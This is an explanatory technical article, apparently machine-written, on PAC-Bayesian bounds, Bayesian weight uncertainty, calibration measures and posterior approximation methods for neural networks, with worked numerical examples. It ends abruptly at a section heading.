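# PAC-Bayesian bounds and Bayesian weight uncertainty in neural networks: when can a prediction be trusted?

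## What it means to trust a classifier's confidence

PAC-Bayesian bounds and Bayesian weight uncertainty both start from a probability distribution over a neural network's internal settings, called weights. Instead of the single fixed set of weights in an ordinary network, a probabilistic neural network has a distribution over possible sets, which learning reshapes. Bayesian methods use this distribution to estimate how uncertain each prediction is. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") uses it to prove an upper limit on the average error on new data. The two results are easy to confuse because both seem to show whether the network can be trusted, but a limit on average error doesn't guarantee that the network's confidence in a particular prediction is justified.

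### Where the probabilities come from

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, for example chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". A neural network does this by passing the numbers that describe the input through layers of arithmetic. The arithmetic uses numbers called weights, often millions of them, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples with known classes. The last layer gives each class a score. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, so that the final values are positive and sum to one. The largest value is the network's confidence in its prediction.

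The softmax outputs have the form of probabilities, but the softmax does not ensure that they match how often each class is correct. It turns scores of 2 and 0 into 0.88 and 0.12. Doubling the scores to 4 and 0 changes the outputs to 0.98 and 0.02, but the predicted class and its chance of being right stay the same. Training tends to favour larger scores because the usual objective rewards a high probability on the correct class of each training example. A network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still improve the objective by scaling up its scores. This also raises its confidence on new inputs, even if its accuracy does not improve.

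Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, reported that the confidence of neural networks at the time matched their accuracy poorly, unlike that of networks from a decade earlier. Depth and width were among the factors that affected calibration. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a single number, worked well as a correction on most of their datasets.

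### Average error

A loss measures how bad a prediction is. The simplest is 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one. The risk is the expected loss on new data from the same population, which for 0-1 loss is the true error rate. We cannot observe the risk directly because it depends on cases we haven't seen. The empirical risk is the average loss on a sample, so 30 mistakes on 1,000 X-rays give an empirical risk of 3%. On the training examples, the empirical risk is usually lower than the risk, because training chose the weights to fit those examples. PAC-Bayes bounds use the empirical risk to bound the risk.

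The condition "from the same population" fails under distribution shift, when the population a classifier is used on differs from the one that supplied the data. This can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see older patients. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, point out that most procedures for measuring uncertainty are calibrated only when the data come independently from one unchanging distribution. Whether the reported uncertainty rises when this condition fails depends on the method.

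### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 60 of 100 events that are each given a probability of 0.6 should occur (Höltgen, 2026, *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*). Höltgen also uses a rain forecast to show why calibration is useful. Suppose that being without an umbrella in the rain causes 3 units of annoyance and carrying one on a dry day causes 1. If the chance of rain is *p*, carrying an umbrella causes 1 − *p* units on average and leaving it at home causes 3*p*, so carrying it is better when *p* exceeds 0.25. If the forecasts are calibrated at every stated value, this rule gives the lowest total annoyance of any rule that sets a threshold on the forecast. The forecasts also let us calculate that total in advance, but they don't tell us which days will be wet.

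The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. With *n* predictions sorted into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where acc is the share of right predictions in a group and conf is its average confidence. Take a classifier that makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 80 are right, and 100 at confidence 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gap is 0.1 in one group and zero in the other. Each group holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

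ECE is an average, so when it is 0.05, individual confidences can still be more than five points from the truth. Here half of them are ten points too high. ECE also depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries between groups, and Haußmann and colleagues warn that it can mask subtle failures. It is usually computed only for the top class. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) distinguishes this top-label calibration from canonical calibration, a stronger condition that covers the probabilities of all the classes together. A network can have top-label calibration without canonical calibration, which matters to a doctor who wants to know the probability of the second diagnosis on the list.

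Measured calibration also depends on which cases happen to be sampled. Höltgen bounds this effect for a cruder measure, the average prediction minus the average outcome. If predictions are 0.2 too high on average across a population, at most about 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 cases would show a gap below 0.05. A few hundred cases are therefore enough to detect gross overconfidence, provided that they represent the population.

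### Calibrated and useless

If a disease affects 5% of people, a classifier that ignores its input and gives everyone a 5% chance of having it is perfectly calibrated. It predicts "healthy" for everyone with confidence 0.95 and is right 95% of the time, but it misses every patient. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, use this kind of classifier, which always outputs the base rate, to argue that calibration measures should not be used to judge how good a classifier's probabilities are. They would keep these measures as a diagnostic for developers, who can repair a miscalibrated system.

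Ferrer and Ramos instead recommend proper scoring rules, which are penalties whose expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones. Two of these, the Brier score and log loss, date from the 1950s. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the class that occurred, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Log loss therefore penalizes confident mistakes very heavily, while the Brier score has a maximum value.

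*Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) gives a formula that shows what such a score adds to the ECE. The mean squared error equals the variance of the outcome, minus the sharpness (how much of that variance the predictions account for), plus a miscalibration term. In the example with 200 predictions, the outcome is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Overall 70% are right, so the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The two groups have accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6, which gives a sharpness of 0.01, and the miscalibration term is 0.005. The Brier score is therefore 0.21 − 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.205. If the classifier had stated 0.7 every time, its ECE would have been zero, but its Brier score would have been slightly worse, at 0.21, because its confidence would no longer have distinguished the more accurate group from the less accurate one.

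Ferrer and Ramos argue persuasively about how to choose between two classifiers. Their advice is less helpful to someone who has only one classifier and must decide what its confidence of 0.9 means. That person still has reason to assess calibration on its own.

### Three separate questions

Trust in a classifier depends on how often it errs, whether its probabilities match observed frequencies, and whether it is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. This third property, error ranking, determines whether a hospital can safely let the network handle the confident cases and pass the rest to a doctor, which is called selective classification. A common measure of error ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting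 half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The answers can be completely different. The rows of the table below differ only in their confidences. Each row has the same 200 predictions, 60 of which are wrong.

| Confidence attached to the predictions | Error rate | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on one group, 0.6 on the other (the original) | 30% | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.205 |
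| 0.8 on one group, 0.6 on the other | 30% | 0 | 0.62 | 0.200 |
| 0.7 on everything | 30% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| 0.95 on every right prediction, 0.85 on every wrong one | 30% | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.219 |

Lowering 0.9 to 0.8 corrects the miscalibration without changing how the cases are ranked. The bottom row, an artificial example, shows that a classifier can be badly calibrated and still rank cases well. Its confidences are much too high, but a doctor who rechecked the 60 least confident cases would catch every error. It also has the worst Brier score in the table, so a proper scoring rule is not a reliable measure of ranking either.

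Accuracy, calibration and error ranking also do not always go together in real systems. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave 80 language models a hard multiple-choice test and estimated each model's confidence from the probabilities of the words it produced, from a number it stated, and from hedges such as "probably" in its answer. GPT-4.1 was among the more accurate models but was poorly calibrated, while Qwen3-235B-A22B was less accurate but gave more reliable estimates of its uncertainty. Good calibration did not guarantee good error ranking, meaning lower confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for selective classification, and adds that some popular recalibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram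 binning, for example, gives every case in a group the same confidence, which erases the order within the group.

Calibration and selective prediction are separate in principle but can be related in practice. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) evaluated MedFuse, a clinical classifier, on 25 medical conditions while discarding its least confident predictions. Performance on the remaining cases should have improved steadily, but for many conditions it did not. The problem was worse for conditions where MedFuse was more poorly calibrated on the positive class, the patients who had the condition. This is probably because even a strict confidence cut-off keeps errors in which the network confidently classifies sick patients as healthy. Overall ECE can hide this poor calibration when most patients in the sample are healthy.

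### A distribution over weights

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to the average error. A bound might establish, with 95% probability over the draw of the sample, that the error rate is at most 5%, but it would not show whether the classifier is wrong about a particular X-ray. Modeling weight uncertainty is meant to improve calibration and error ranking. Many settings of the weights fit the same training data about equally well but give different predictions on new inputs. Averaging their probabilities should therefore reduce unwarranted confidence, and their disagreement should help identify doubtful cases, though experiments are needed to determine how well this works.

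Both approaches need a prior and a posterior. The prior is a distribution over weights, chosen independently of the data used to evaluate the bound or the likelihood (the probability that given weights assign to the observed data). The posterior is the distribution over weights after learning. In Bayesian statistics, the prior expresses belief, and Bayes' rule multiplies it by the likelihood and rescales the result to obtain the posterior. In PAC-Bayes, the prior need not express anyone's belief, and the posterior may be any distribution, including one that Bayes' rule would never produce. Haußmann and colleagues caution that the shared names can mislead for this reason.

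The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior *Q* has moved from the prior *P*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}\right].$$

The KL divergence of the posterior from the prior is the average, over weights *w* drawn from the posterior, of the logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior probability, measured in nats. If the prior spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 candidate networks and the posterior puts all of its probability on one of them, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If the posterior is instead spread evenly over 100 of the candidates, the divergence is only ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. PAC-Bayes bounds loosen as this divergence grows, so a posterior spread over very many models with similar error may have a better guarantee than any single one of them, as McAllester notes in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model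 Selection* (2003).

Bayesian methods for neural networks predate PAC-Bayes. MacKay (1992) derived error bars for a network's weights and outputs in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*. A companion paper, *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, argued that a classifier's output should be averaged over the posterior, which makes its probabilities less extreme than those of the single most probable network, and found that this improved performance. From 1992, Neal worked on methods that sample networks from the posterior by simulation, and published the results in a 1994 thesis and then a book, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1996). PAC-Bayes grew out of the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework in learning theory, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Shawe-Taylor and Williamson (1997) combined PAC and Bayesian methods in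 *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator*, and McAllester (1999) extended the approach to any prior over any set of models in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*. The guarantees hold even when the prior is wrong, but they are weak if the prior favours models that fit poorly.

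## Learning a distribution over weights

For training data *D* and weights *w*, Bayes' rule gives the posterior as

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)},\qquad p(D)=\int p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

The likelihood *p*(*D* | *w*) is the product of the probabilities that a network with weights *w* gives to the correct classes of the training examples, so its negative logarithm is the total log loss. The likelihood is easy to calculate for any one setting of the weights. The evidence, *p*(*D*), is hard to calculate because it averages the likelihood over every possible setting. A grid with ten values for each of 1,000 weights would have 10<sup>1000</sup> points, and most networks have far more than 1,000 weights.

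The integral has an exact solution when the predictions depend linearly on the weights and both the prior and the noise are Gaussian. The posterior is then Gaussian too. A neural network multiplies weights from different layers and passes the results through non-linear functions, so this solution doesn't apply. Practical methods therefore approximate the posterior.

### The evidence lower bound

Variational inference picks a family of simple distributions and searches it for the member *q* with the smallest KL divergence from the true posterior. This looks circular, since nobody can calculate the true posterior, but Bayes' rule provides a way out. Substituting it into the definition of the divergence gives

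$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln q(w)-\ln p(w)-\ln p(D\mid w)\big]+\ln p(D).$$

The first two terms in the square brackets average to the KL divergence of *q* from the prior. Rearranging,

$$\ln p(D)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(D\mid w)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w)\big)}_{\text{ELBO}}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the quantity above the brace can't exceed the logarithm of the evidence and is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The left-hand side does not depend on *q*, so changing *q* to raise the ELBO by one nat lowers the KL divergence between *q* and the true posterior by one nat. The ELBO contains only the likelihood, the prior and *q*, all of which we can evaluate.

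Suppose there are only two candidate networks, with equal prior probability and likelihoods of 0.08 and 0.02. The evidence is 0.05, its logarithm is −3.00, and the true posterior gives the candidates probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If *q* keeps the prior's even split, the ELBO is −3.22. If *q* puts all its probability on the better candidate, the fit improves by 0.69 nats but the KL term rises by the same amount, so the ELBO is still −3.22. Only the true posterior reaches −3.00. PAC-Bayes bounds make a similar trade between fit and distance from a prior, but they limit the error rate instead of the evidence.

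### Bayes by Backprop

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) introduced Bayes by Backprop, an algorithm that maximises the ELBO with the same gradient calculations used to train ordinary networks. It gives each weight its own Gaussian distribution, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and treats the weights as independent, which is called the mean-field approximation. This only doubles the number of quantities to learn.

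When the prior is also Gaussian, the KL term has an exact formula. For one weight with posterior mean and spread *μ<sub>Q</sub>* and *σ<sub>Q</sub>* and prior mean and spread *μ<sub>P</sub>* and *σ<sub>P</sub>*,

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln\frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma_Q}+\frac{\sigma_Q^2+(\mu_Q-\mu_P)^2}{2\sigma_P^2}-\frac12.$$

For a weight with mean 0.1 and spread 0.05, and a prior with mean 0 and spread 0.1, the three terms are 0.693, 0.625 and −0.5, which sum to a divergence of about 0.82 nats. Moving the mean accounts for 0.50 of this and halving the spread for 0.32. If the prior's spread were 1, the divergence would be 2.5 nats, because the posterior would be much narrower than the prior. With independent weights, the divergence for the whole network is the sum of the divergences for each weight.

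The other half of the ELBO, the expected log-likelihood, has no such formula, so the algorithm estimates it from random draws. Gradient methods need the derivative of the loss with respect to *μ* and *σ*, but a random draw has no obvious derivative. Bayes by Backprop therefore uses the reparametrisation trick, which writes the draw as a fixed function of *μ*, *σ* and separate noise. One training step for the weight above runs as follows.

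1. Draw a number *ε* from a Gaussian with mean 0 and spread 1. Suppose that it is 1.2.
2. Set *w* = *μ* + *σε* = 0.1 + 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.16. To keep *σ* positive, the algorithm stores a number *ρ* and calculates *σ* = ln(1 + *e<sup>ρ</sup>*). Here *ρ* is −2.97.
3. Run the training examples through the network with the drawn weights. Backpropagation, the standard method for finding how the loss depends on each weight, gives the slope of the total log loss at *w*. Suppose that it is 2.
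4. Convert this slope into slopes for *μ* and *ρ*. Raising *μ* by a small amount raises *w* by the same amount, so the slope for *μ* is also 2. Raising *ρ* changes *w* at the rate *ε*/(1 + *e*<sup>−*ρ*</sup>), or about 0.059, so the slope for *ρ* is 0.12.
5. Add the slopes of the KL term. Differentiating the formula gives 10 for *μ* and −0.73 for *ρ*.
6. Move *μ* and *ρ* against their total slopes of 12 and −0.61. With a learning rate of 0.001, the mean falls from 0.1 to 0.088 and the spread widens very slightly.

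In this step, the prior influences the weight's distribution more than the data does. If the predictions on the training examples depended strongly on this weight, draws far from a good value would raise the log loss, and repeated steps would narrow the spread. When a weight has no effect on the predictions, its distribution gradually returns to the prior, where the penalty for differing from the prior is zero.

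Blundell and colleagues also estimated the KL term from the drawn weights, by averaging ln *q*(*w*) − ln *p*(*w*), instead of using the exact formula. The estimate worked as well as the formula where one existed, and it also let them use priors for which there is none. Their best prior was a mixture of two Gaussians centred on zero. The narrow one pulls most weights towards zero, while the wide one allows a few to be large. Results got worse when they learned the prior's settings during training. A prior has few settings, so it adapts quickly to the poor weights found at the start, and the KL term then penalises moving away from them.

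Training usually splits the data into minibatches and goes through all of them once per epoch. The full KL term must count only once per epoch, so each of *M* minibatches can carry 1/*M* of it. Blundell and colleagues preferred to give the first minibatch about half, the next about a quarter and so on. With three minibatches, the shares are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

A single draw gives a noisy gradient. Several draws reduce the noise, but each needs its own pass through the network. Özdemir, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning*, point out that *s* draws in effect multiply the size of the model in memory by *s*. They divided the draws among graphics processors, so each held only its own share. When they increased the number of processors and draws in proportion, training time barely changed. For a fixed number of draws, the usual method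 of dividing the data among the processors was faster.

### Shrinking the KL term

The KL divergence is summed over the weights, so in a large network it can exceed any possible improvement in fit. At 0.82 nats each, a million weights have a KL divergence of 818,000 nats. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images in ten classes. A network that gives every digit a probability of 0.1 has a total log loss of 60,000 × ln 10, or about 138,000 nats, so even a perfect fit can reduce the loss by no more than that. Maximising the ELBO therefore pushes most weights back towards the prior, and the network may underfit.

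Practitioners often multiply the KL term by a factor *λ* below 1, such as 0.1. Some also doubt that the usual prior should get its full weight. That prior, a Gaussian centred on zero, has its highest density where every weight is zero, and a network with those weights makes the same prediction for every input. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel and colleagues, 2020) found that artificially sharpened posteriors, called cold posteriors, predicted better than the posterior given by Bayes' rule.

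Shrinking the KL term has a precise statistical meaning. Since

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\ln p(D\mid w)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}=\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\tfrac1\lambda\ln p(D\mid w)\right]-\mathrm{KL}\right),$$

setting *λ* to 0.1 has the same effect as counting every training example ten times. In the example with two candidate networks, this raises the probability of the better one from 0.8 to 0.999999, although no new evidence has arrived. Where the data determine a weight's spread, the spread falls to about a third of its proper value, because it scales with the square root of *λ*. The new objective can also exceed ln *p*(*D*), so it is no longer a lower bound on the evidence.

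A distribution over weights learned with a smaller KL term may still give a useful classifier, and a PAC-Bayes bound can still cover it if the bound includes the full KL divergence. But the distribution's spreads no longer represent the uncertainty that the prior and the data jointly support. Better accuracy after shrinking the KL term is therefore poor evidence that the network's uncertainty estimates are reliable.

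Two similar-looking adjustments are harmless. The minibatch shares above add up to one over an epoch, so the KL term keeps its full weight. The training loop that Özdemir and colleagues describe divides the KL term by the number of training examples, but it also averages the log loss over examples, so both terms of the ELBO shrink by the same factor.

### What independent weights leave out

Even with the full KL term, the mean-field approximation can badly understate uncertainty. Suppose the training data constrain the sum of two weights fairly well but their difference only weakly. In the true posterior, each weight might have a spread of 1 and the two a correlation of −0.95. The sum then has a spread of 0.32 and the difference a spread of 1.97.

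No pair of independent Gaussians can reproduce this pattern. In the pair that maximises the ELBO, each weight has a spread of only 0.31, so the sum and the difference each have a spread of 0.44. This makes the sum somewhat too uncertain, while the difference appears more than four times as certain as it should. Wider independent spreads would lower the ELBO, because many draws would then have the wrong sum and fit the data badly.

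The loss matters most for inputs that lie between clusters of training data, such as teenagers when a diagnostic network was trained only on young children and adults. Many curves pass through both clusters and diverge in the gap. To represent them all, the network's weights must vary together so that their changes cancel out at the clusters and add up between them, which independent weights can't do.

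Foong and colleagues (2020), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved a limit of this kind for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The theorem concerns three inputs on a line through the origin, two on opposite sides of the origin and a third closer to it than either. With independent Gaussian weights, the output variance at the third input can't exceed the sum of the variances at the other two. If the variance is 0.01 at each of two clusters in this arrangement, it is at most 0.02 at the third input in the gap, however wide the gap is. The theorem does not extend to deeper networks, which can in principle represent more uncertainty between clusters, but in the paper's experiments variational training still tended not to find solutions that did.

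Ignoring correlations between a network's hidden units (its intermediate outputs) leads to a similar error. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, give the example of a network that copies one random input into *m* hidden units and averages them. The output equals the input, so it has the same variance, but a calculation that treats the units as independent divides the variance by *m*. Their method carries the correlations from layer to layer and needs no random draws. On a variational Bayesian network, the KL divergence between its results and those of extensive simulation was about a tenth of that for a leading method of the same type. The method still approximates each layer's output as Gaussian, and they constructed a small network for which this approximation makes the error arbitrarily large.

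### Other ways to approximate the posterior

The **Laplace approximation** starts from an ordinary trained network. It assumes that the log posterior is roughly a downward-curving parabola around the trained weights, which makes the posterior a Gaussian. Sharper curvature gives a narrower Gaussian. For a single weight, a curvature of 400 gives a standard deviation of 1/√400 = 0.05. With many weights, the curvature is a matrix called the Hessian, and its inverse contains the correlations between weights that the mean-field approximation discards. For a million weights, the Hessian has 10<sup>12</sup> entries, which take up about four terabytes in the usual 32-bit format. Practitioners therefore keep only its diagonal or the blocks for each layer, or apply the approximation only to the last layer.

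**Monte Carlo dropout** leaves dropout on during prediction. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step to prevent overfitting, and normally stops once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) showed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that keeping it on amounts to approximate Bayesian inference. Each pass through the network uses a different random selection, and the variation between predictions serves as a measure of uncertainty. The method needs no change to the network, as Özdemir and colleagues note, but every prediction requires several passes. The variation also depends on the dropout rate, which the developer usually sets by hand. If the rate stays fixed, the on-off pattern is just as variable after a million training examples as after a thousand.

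*A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox et al., 2019) introduced **SWAG** (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian). SWAG keeps training a good network at a fairly high learning rate and records its weights at intervals. It then fits a Gaussian to these snapshots, using a limited number of them, typically 20, to capture correlations between weights. The method assumes that the optimiser's path traces the shape of the posterior. That path also depends on the learning rate and minibatch size, so the fit partly reflects the training settings.

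**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo** (HMC) assumes no particular shape for the posterior. It simulates a ball rolling across a landscape whose height is the negative logarithm of the posterior, with a new random push at the start of each run. An accept-or-reject test at the end of each run corrects the simulation's errors. The test compares the posterior at two settings of the weights, so the unknown evidence cancels out. Given enough time, the samples follow the true posterior, which makes HMC the natural standard for judging the other methods. However, it is slow, since one sample can require thousands of gradient calculations over the whole training set.

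**IVON** (improved variational online Newton) returns to independent Gaussians but learns them with less computation. Adam, the usual optimiser for large networks, keeps a running record for each weight that sets the size of its steps. IVON instead records an estimate of the curvature *h*, obtained by adding noise to the weights and measuring how the gradient changes. The variance is then 1/(*N*(*h* + *δ*)), where *N* is the number of training examples and *δ* the strength of the prior. With 60,000 examples and *h* + *δ* equal to 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.04. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen et al., 2024) reports using IVON to train networks from scratch, including the language model GPT-2. IVON matched or outperformed Adam with nearly the same amount of computation, which weakens the old objection that variational training works only for small networks.

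| Method | Assumed shape of the posterior | Numbers stored for *d* weights | Extra work in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | Independent Gaussians | 2*d* | One or more weight draws per step |
| Laplace | Gaussian around one trained network | Up to about *d*<sup>2</sup>, or 2*d* with a diagonal | One calculation of the curvature afterwards |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Random on-off patterns | *d* | None if the network already uses dropout |
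| SWAG | Gaussian fitted to the optimiser's path | About 22*d* with 20 snapshots | Some further epochs |
| HMC | None | *d* for each sample kept | Very many passes through the data |
| IVON | Independent Gaussians | 2*d* | Close to that of Adam |

### Why the plain Laplace approximation underfits

Networks drawn from a Laplace approximation that keeps all the correlations often fit even the training data badly, though this approximation might seem clearly better than a mean-field one. A network with two weights shows why. Suppose its output is their product, *w*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub>, the correct output is 1, and training has found *w*<sub>1</sub> = *w*<sub>2</sub> = 1. Raising one weight by a small amount *t* and lowering the other by *t* changes the output only to 1 − *t*<sup>2</sup>, so the curvature in this direction is essentially zero and the posterior stays as wide there as the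 prior.

The actual output is (1 + *t*)(1 − *t*) = 1 − *t*<sup>2</sup>. When *t* is 0.1, this is 0.99, which is harmless. But if the prior has a spread of 1 in this direction, the average output over the draws is only 0.5. The settings that keep the output at 1 lie on a curve, while the Gaussian extends along a straight line that touches the curve at one point. A large network has many such directions, and the errors accumulate.

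The usual remedy is to make predictions with a linearised network, a straight-line approximation of the original around the trained weights. In the example, the linearised output stays at 1 however large *t* becomes. The true Hessian of a neural network often has the wrong sign in some directions, so practitioners substitute the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which for the usual losses is the exact curvature of the linearised network. Predicting with the linearised network therefore uses the same model for the spread and the predictions, whereas the plain Laplace approximation combines that spread with predictions from the original network.

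### Varying only what the data leave free

Linearisation also allows a kernel or projected posterior, which varies only along weight directions that leave the training predictions unchanged. Its predictions are therefore uncertain only where the training data do not determine them. For example, if the model is a straight line with slope *a* and intercept *b*, and the only training point is at *x* = 1/3, raising *a* by 3 and lowering *b* by 1 leaves the prediction at that point unchanged. The posterior keeps the prior's full width in this direction and has zero width in the perpendicular direction. If the prior has a spread of 1, the prediction has a spread of zero at *x* = 1/3, 0.3 at *x* = 0 and 1.6 at *x* = 2.

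A network has far too many free directions to store, but an algorithm can still sample from the posterior. It starts with a random change to the weights and removes the part that would affect predictions on one batch of data, then does the same for each of the other batches. It repeats this cycle until there is almost nothing left to remove. For networks with many more weights than training outputs, this needs about as much memory as training, and each cycle takes about as long as a training epoch. Smaller networks may have no perfectly free directions, in which case the algorithm has to use directions with very low curvature instead.

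On test images from four standard datasets, averaging over draws from this posterior gave almost exactly the same accuracy, confidence and log loss as the single trained network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, both were right 89.4% of the time with an average confidence of 95.2%. The posterior avoided underfitting but did not correct the overconfidence. A variant that needs less computation, and preserves only the loss on each training example, did worse, with a log loss of 2.64 on CIFAR-10 instead of 0.42.

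The variance of the predictions was more useful for recognising unfamiliar images. The AUROC is the probability that an unfamiliar image has a higher variance than a familiar one. For a network trained on pictures of clothing and shown handwritten digits, it was 0.94, against 0.80 for a linearised Laplace approximation using the same amount of memory. When the network was trained on digits and shown clothing, the AUROC was only 0.26, so the network was usually less uncertain about clothing than about digits. Weights that are free to vary evidently do not guarantee high uncertainty on every unfamiliar input.

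*VIKING* (Fadel et al., 2025) builds on the same projection, learning one spread for the free directions and another for the rest. It outperformed IVON within the same memory but ran considerably more slowly.

### Posteriors for language models

Even doubling the memory is difficult for a language model with billions of weights. Many developers avoid changing all the weights when they adapt a model to a new task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix *W* and adds a correction *BA*, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a correction of rank 8, this reduces the number of trainable weights from 16.8 million to 65,536. A Bayesian version of LoRA needs a posterior over only the trainable weights.

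In *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, Cong and colleagues (2025) trained such adapters with IVON. Compared with AdamW, a standard version of Adam, their method raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B (about three billion weights) on commonsense reasoning questions by 1.3 percentage points and lowered its ECE by 5.4 points. It also outperformed Laplace-LoRA, which fits a Laplace approximation to a finished adapter, and BLoB, which learns the means and spreads during fine-tuning, much like Bayes by Backprop.

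All these methods keep the frozen weights at a single setting, so the posterior can reflect uncertainty about how to adapt the model to the new task, but not about what the model learned before. If the original model learned a false medical claim, the adapted model may repeat it with the same confidence for every adapter drawn from the posterior.

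## From many sampled networks to an uncertainty score for one input

To make a prediction from a posterior over weights, a program draws *M* settings *w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w<sub>M</sub>*, runs the same input *x* through each of the resulting networks and averages their probabilities:

$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,w_m).$$

This average is the prediction of the averaged classifier. The random classifier, which most PAC-Bayes bounds cover, instead samples one new network for each prediction.

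The result depends on whether the program averages the probabilities or the scores that go into the softmax. If two draws give a class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.60, averaging the probabilities gives 0.795, while averaging the scores and then applying the softmax gives 0.92. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that this choice shifts both confidence and calibration. The result also depends on the number of draws. Suppose half the posterior gives a probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.01, so the exact average is 0.5. With only ten draws, there is about a one in three chance that seven or more come from the same half, which moves the average to about 0.7 or higher, or about 0.3 or lower.

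### Entropy and mutual information

The averaged probabilities hide whether the draws agreed. Entropy helps recover this information. The entropy of a distribution *p* over classes is

$$H[p]=-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y),$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, the maximum is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Expected entropy is the average of the entropies of the separate draws. Their difference is the mutual information between the class and the weights:

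$$\underbrace{H[\bar p(y\mid x)]}_{\text{predictive entropy}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}H[p(y\mid x,w_m)]}_{\text{expected entropy}}+\underbrace{I(y;w\mid x)}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

Suppose a classifier with two classes receives two inputs, A and B. For A, every draw gives the first class a probability of 0.5. For B, half the draws give it 0.99 and half give it 0.01. The averaged prediction is 0.5 for both inputs, with a predictive entropy of 0.69 nats. Mutual information is this entropy minus the average entropy of the individual draws. Each draw has an entropy of 0.69 for A and 0.056 for B, so the mutual information is 0 for A and about 0.64 for B. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares situations like A to several doctors who all feel too unsure to make a diagnosis, and situations like B to doctors who make contradictory diagnoses.

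Mutual information is also the average KL divergence of the draws' predictions from the averaged prediction, so it is zero exactly when all the draws agree. It measures how much we would expect to learn about the weights from seeing the true class of *x*. Researchers use it for this reason in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples people label next.

Researchers usually interpret expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data and remains even when the right weights are known. They interpret mutual information as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right weights. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) still uses this split and calls it crucial for decisions, because collecting more data reduces only the epistemic part. On this reading, more training examples would help with input B,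 but input A would need a different kind of measurement, such as another medical test.

### Referring the doubtful cases

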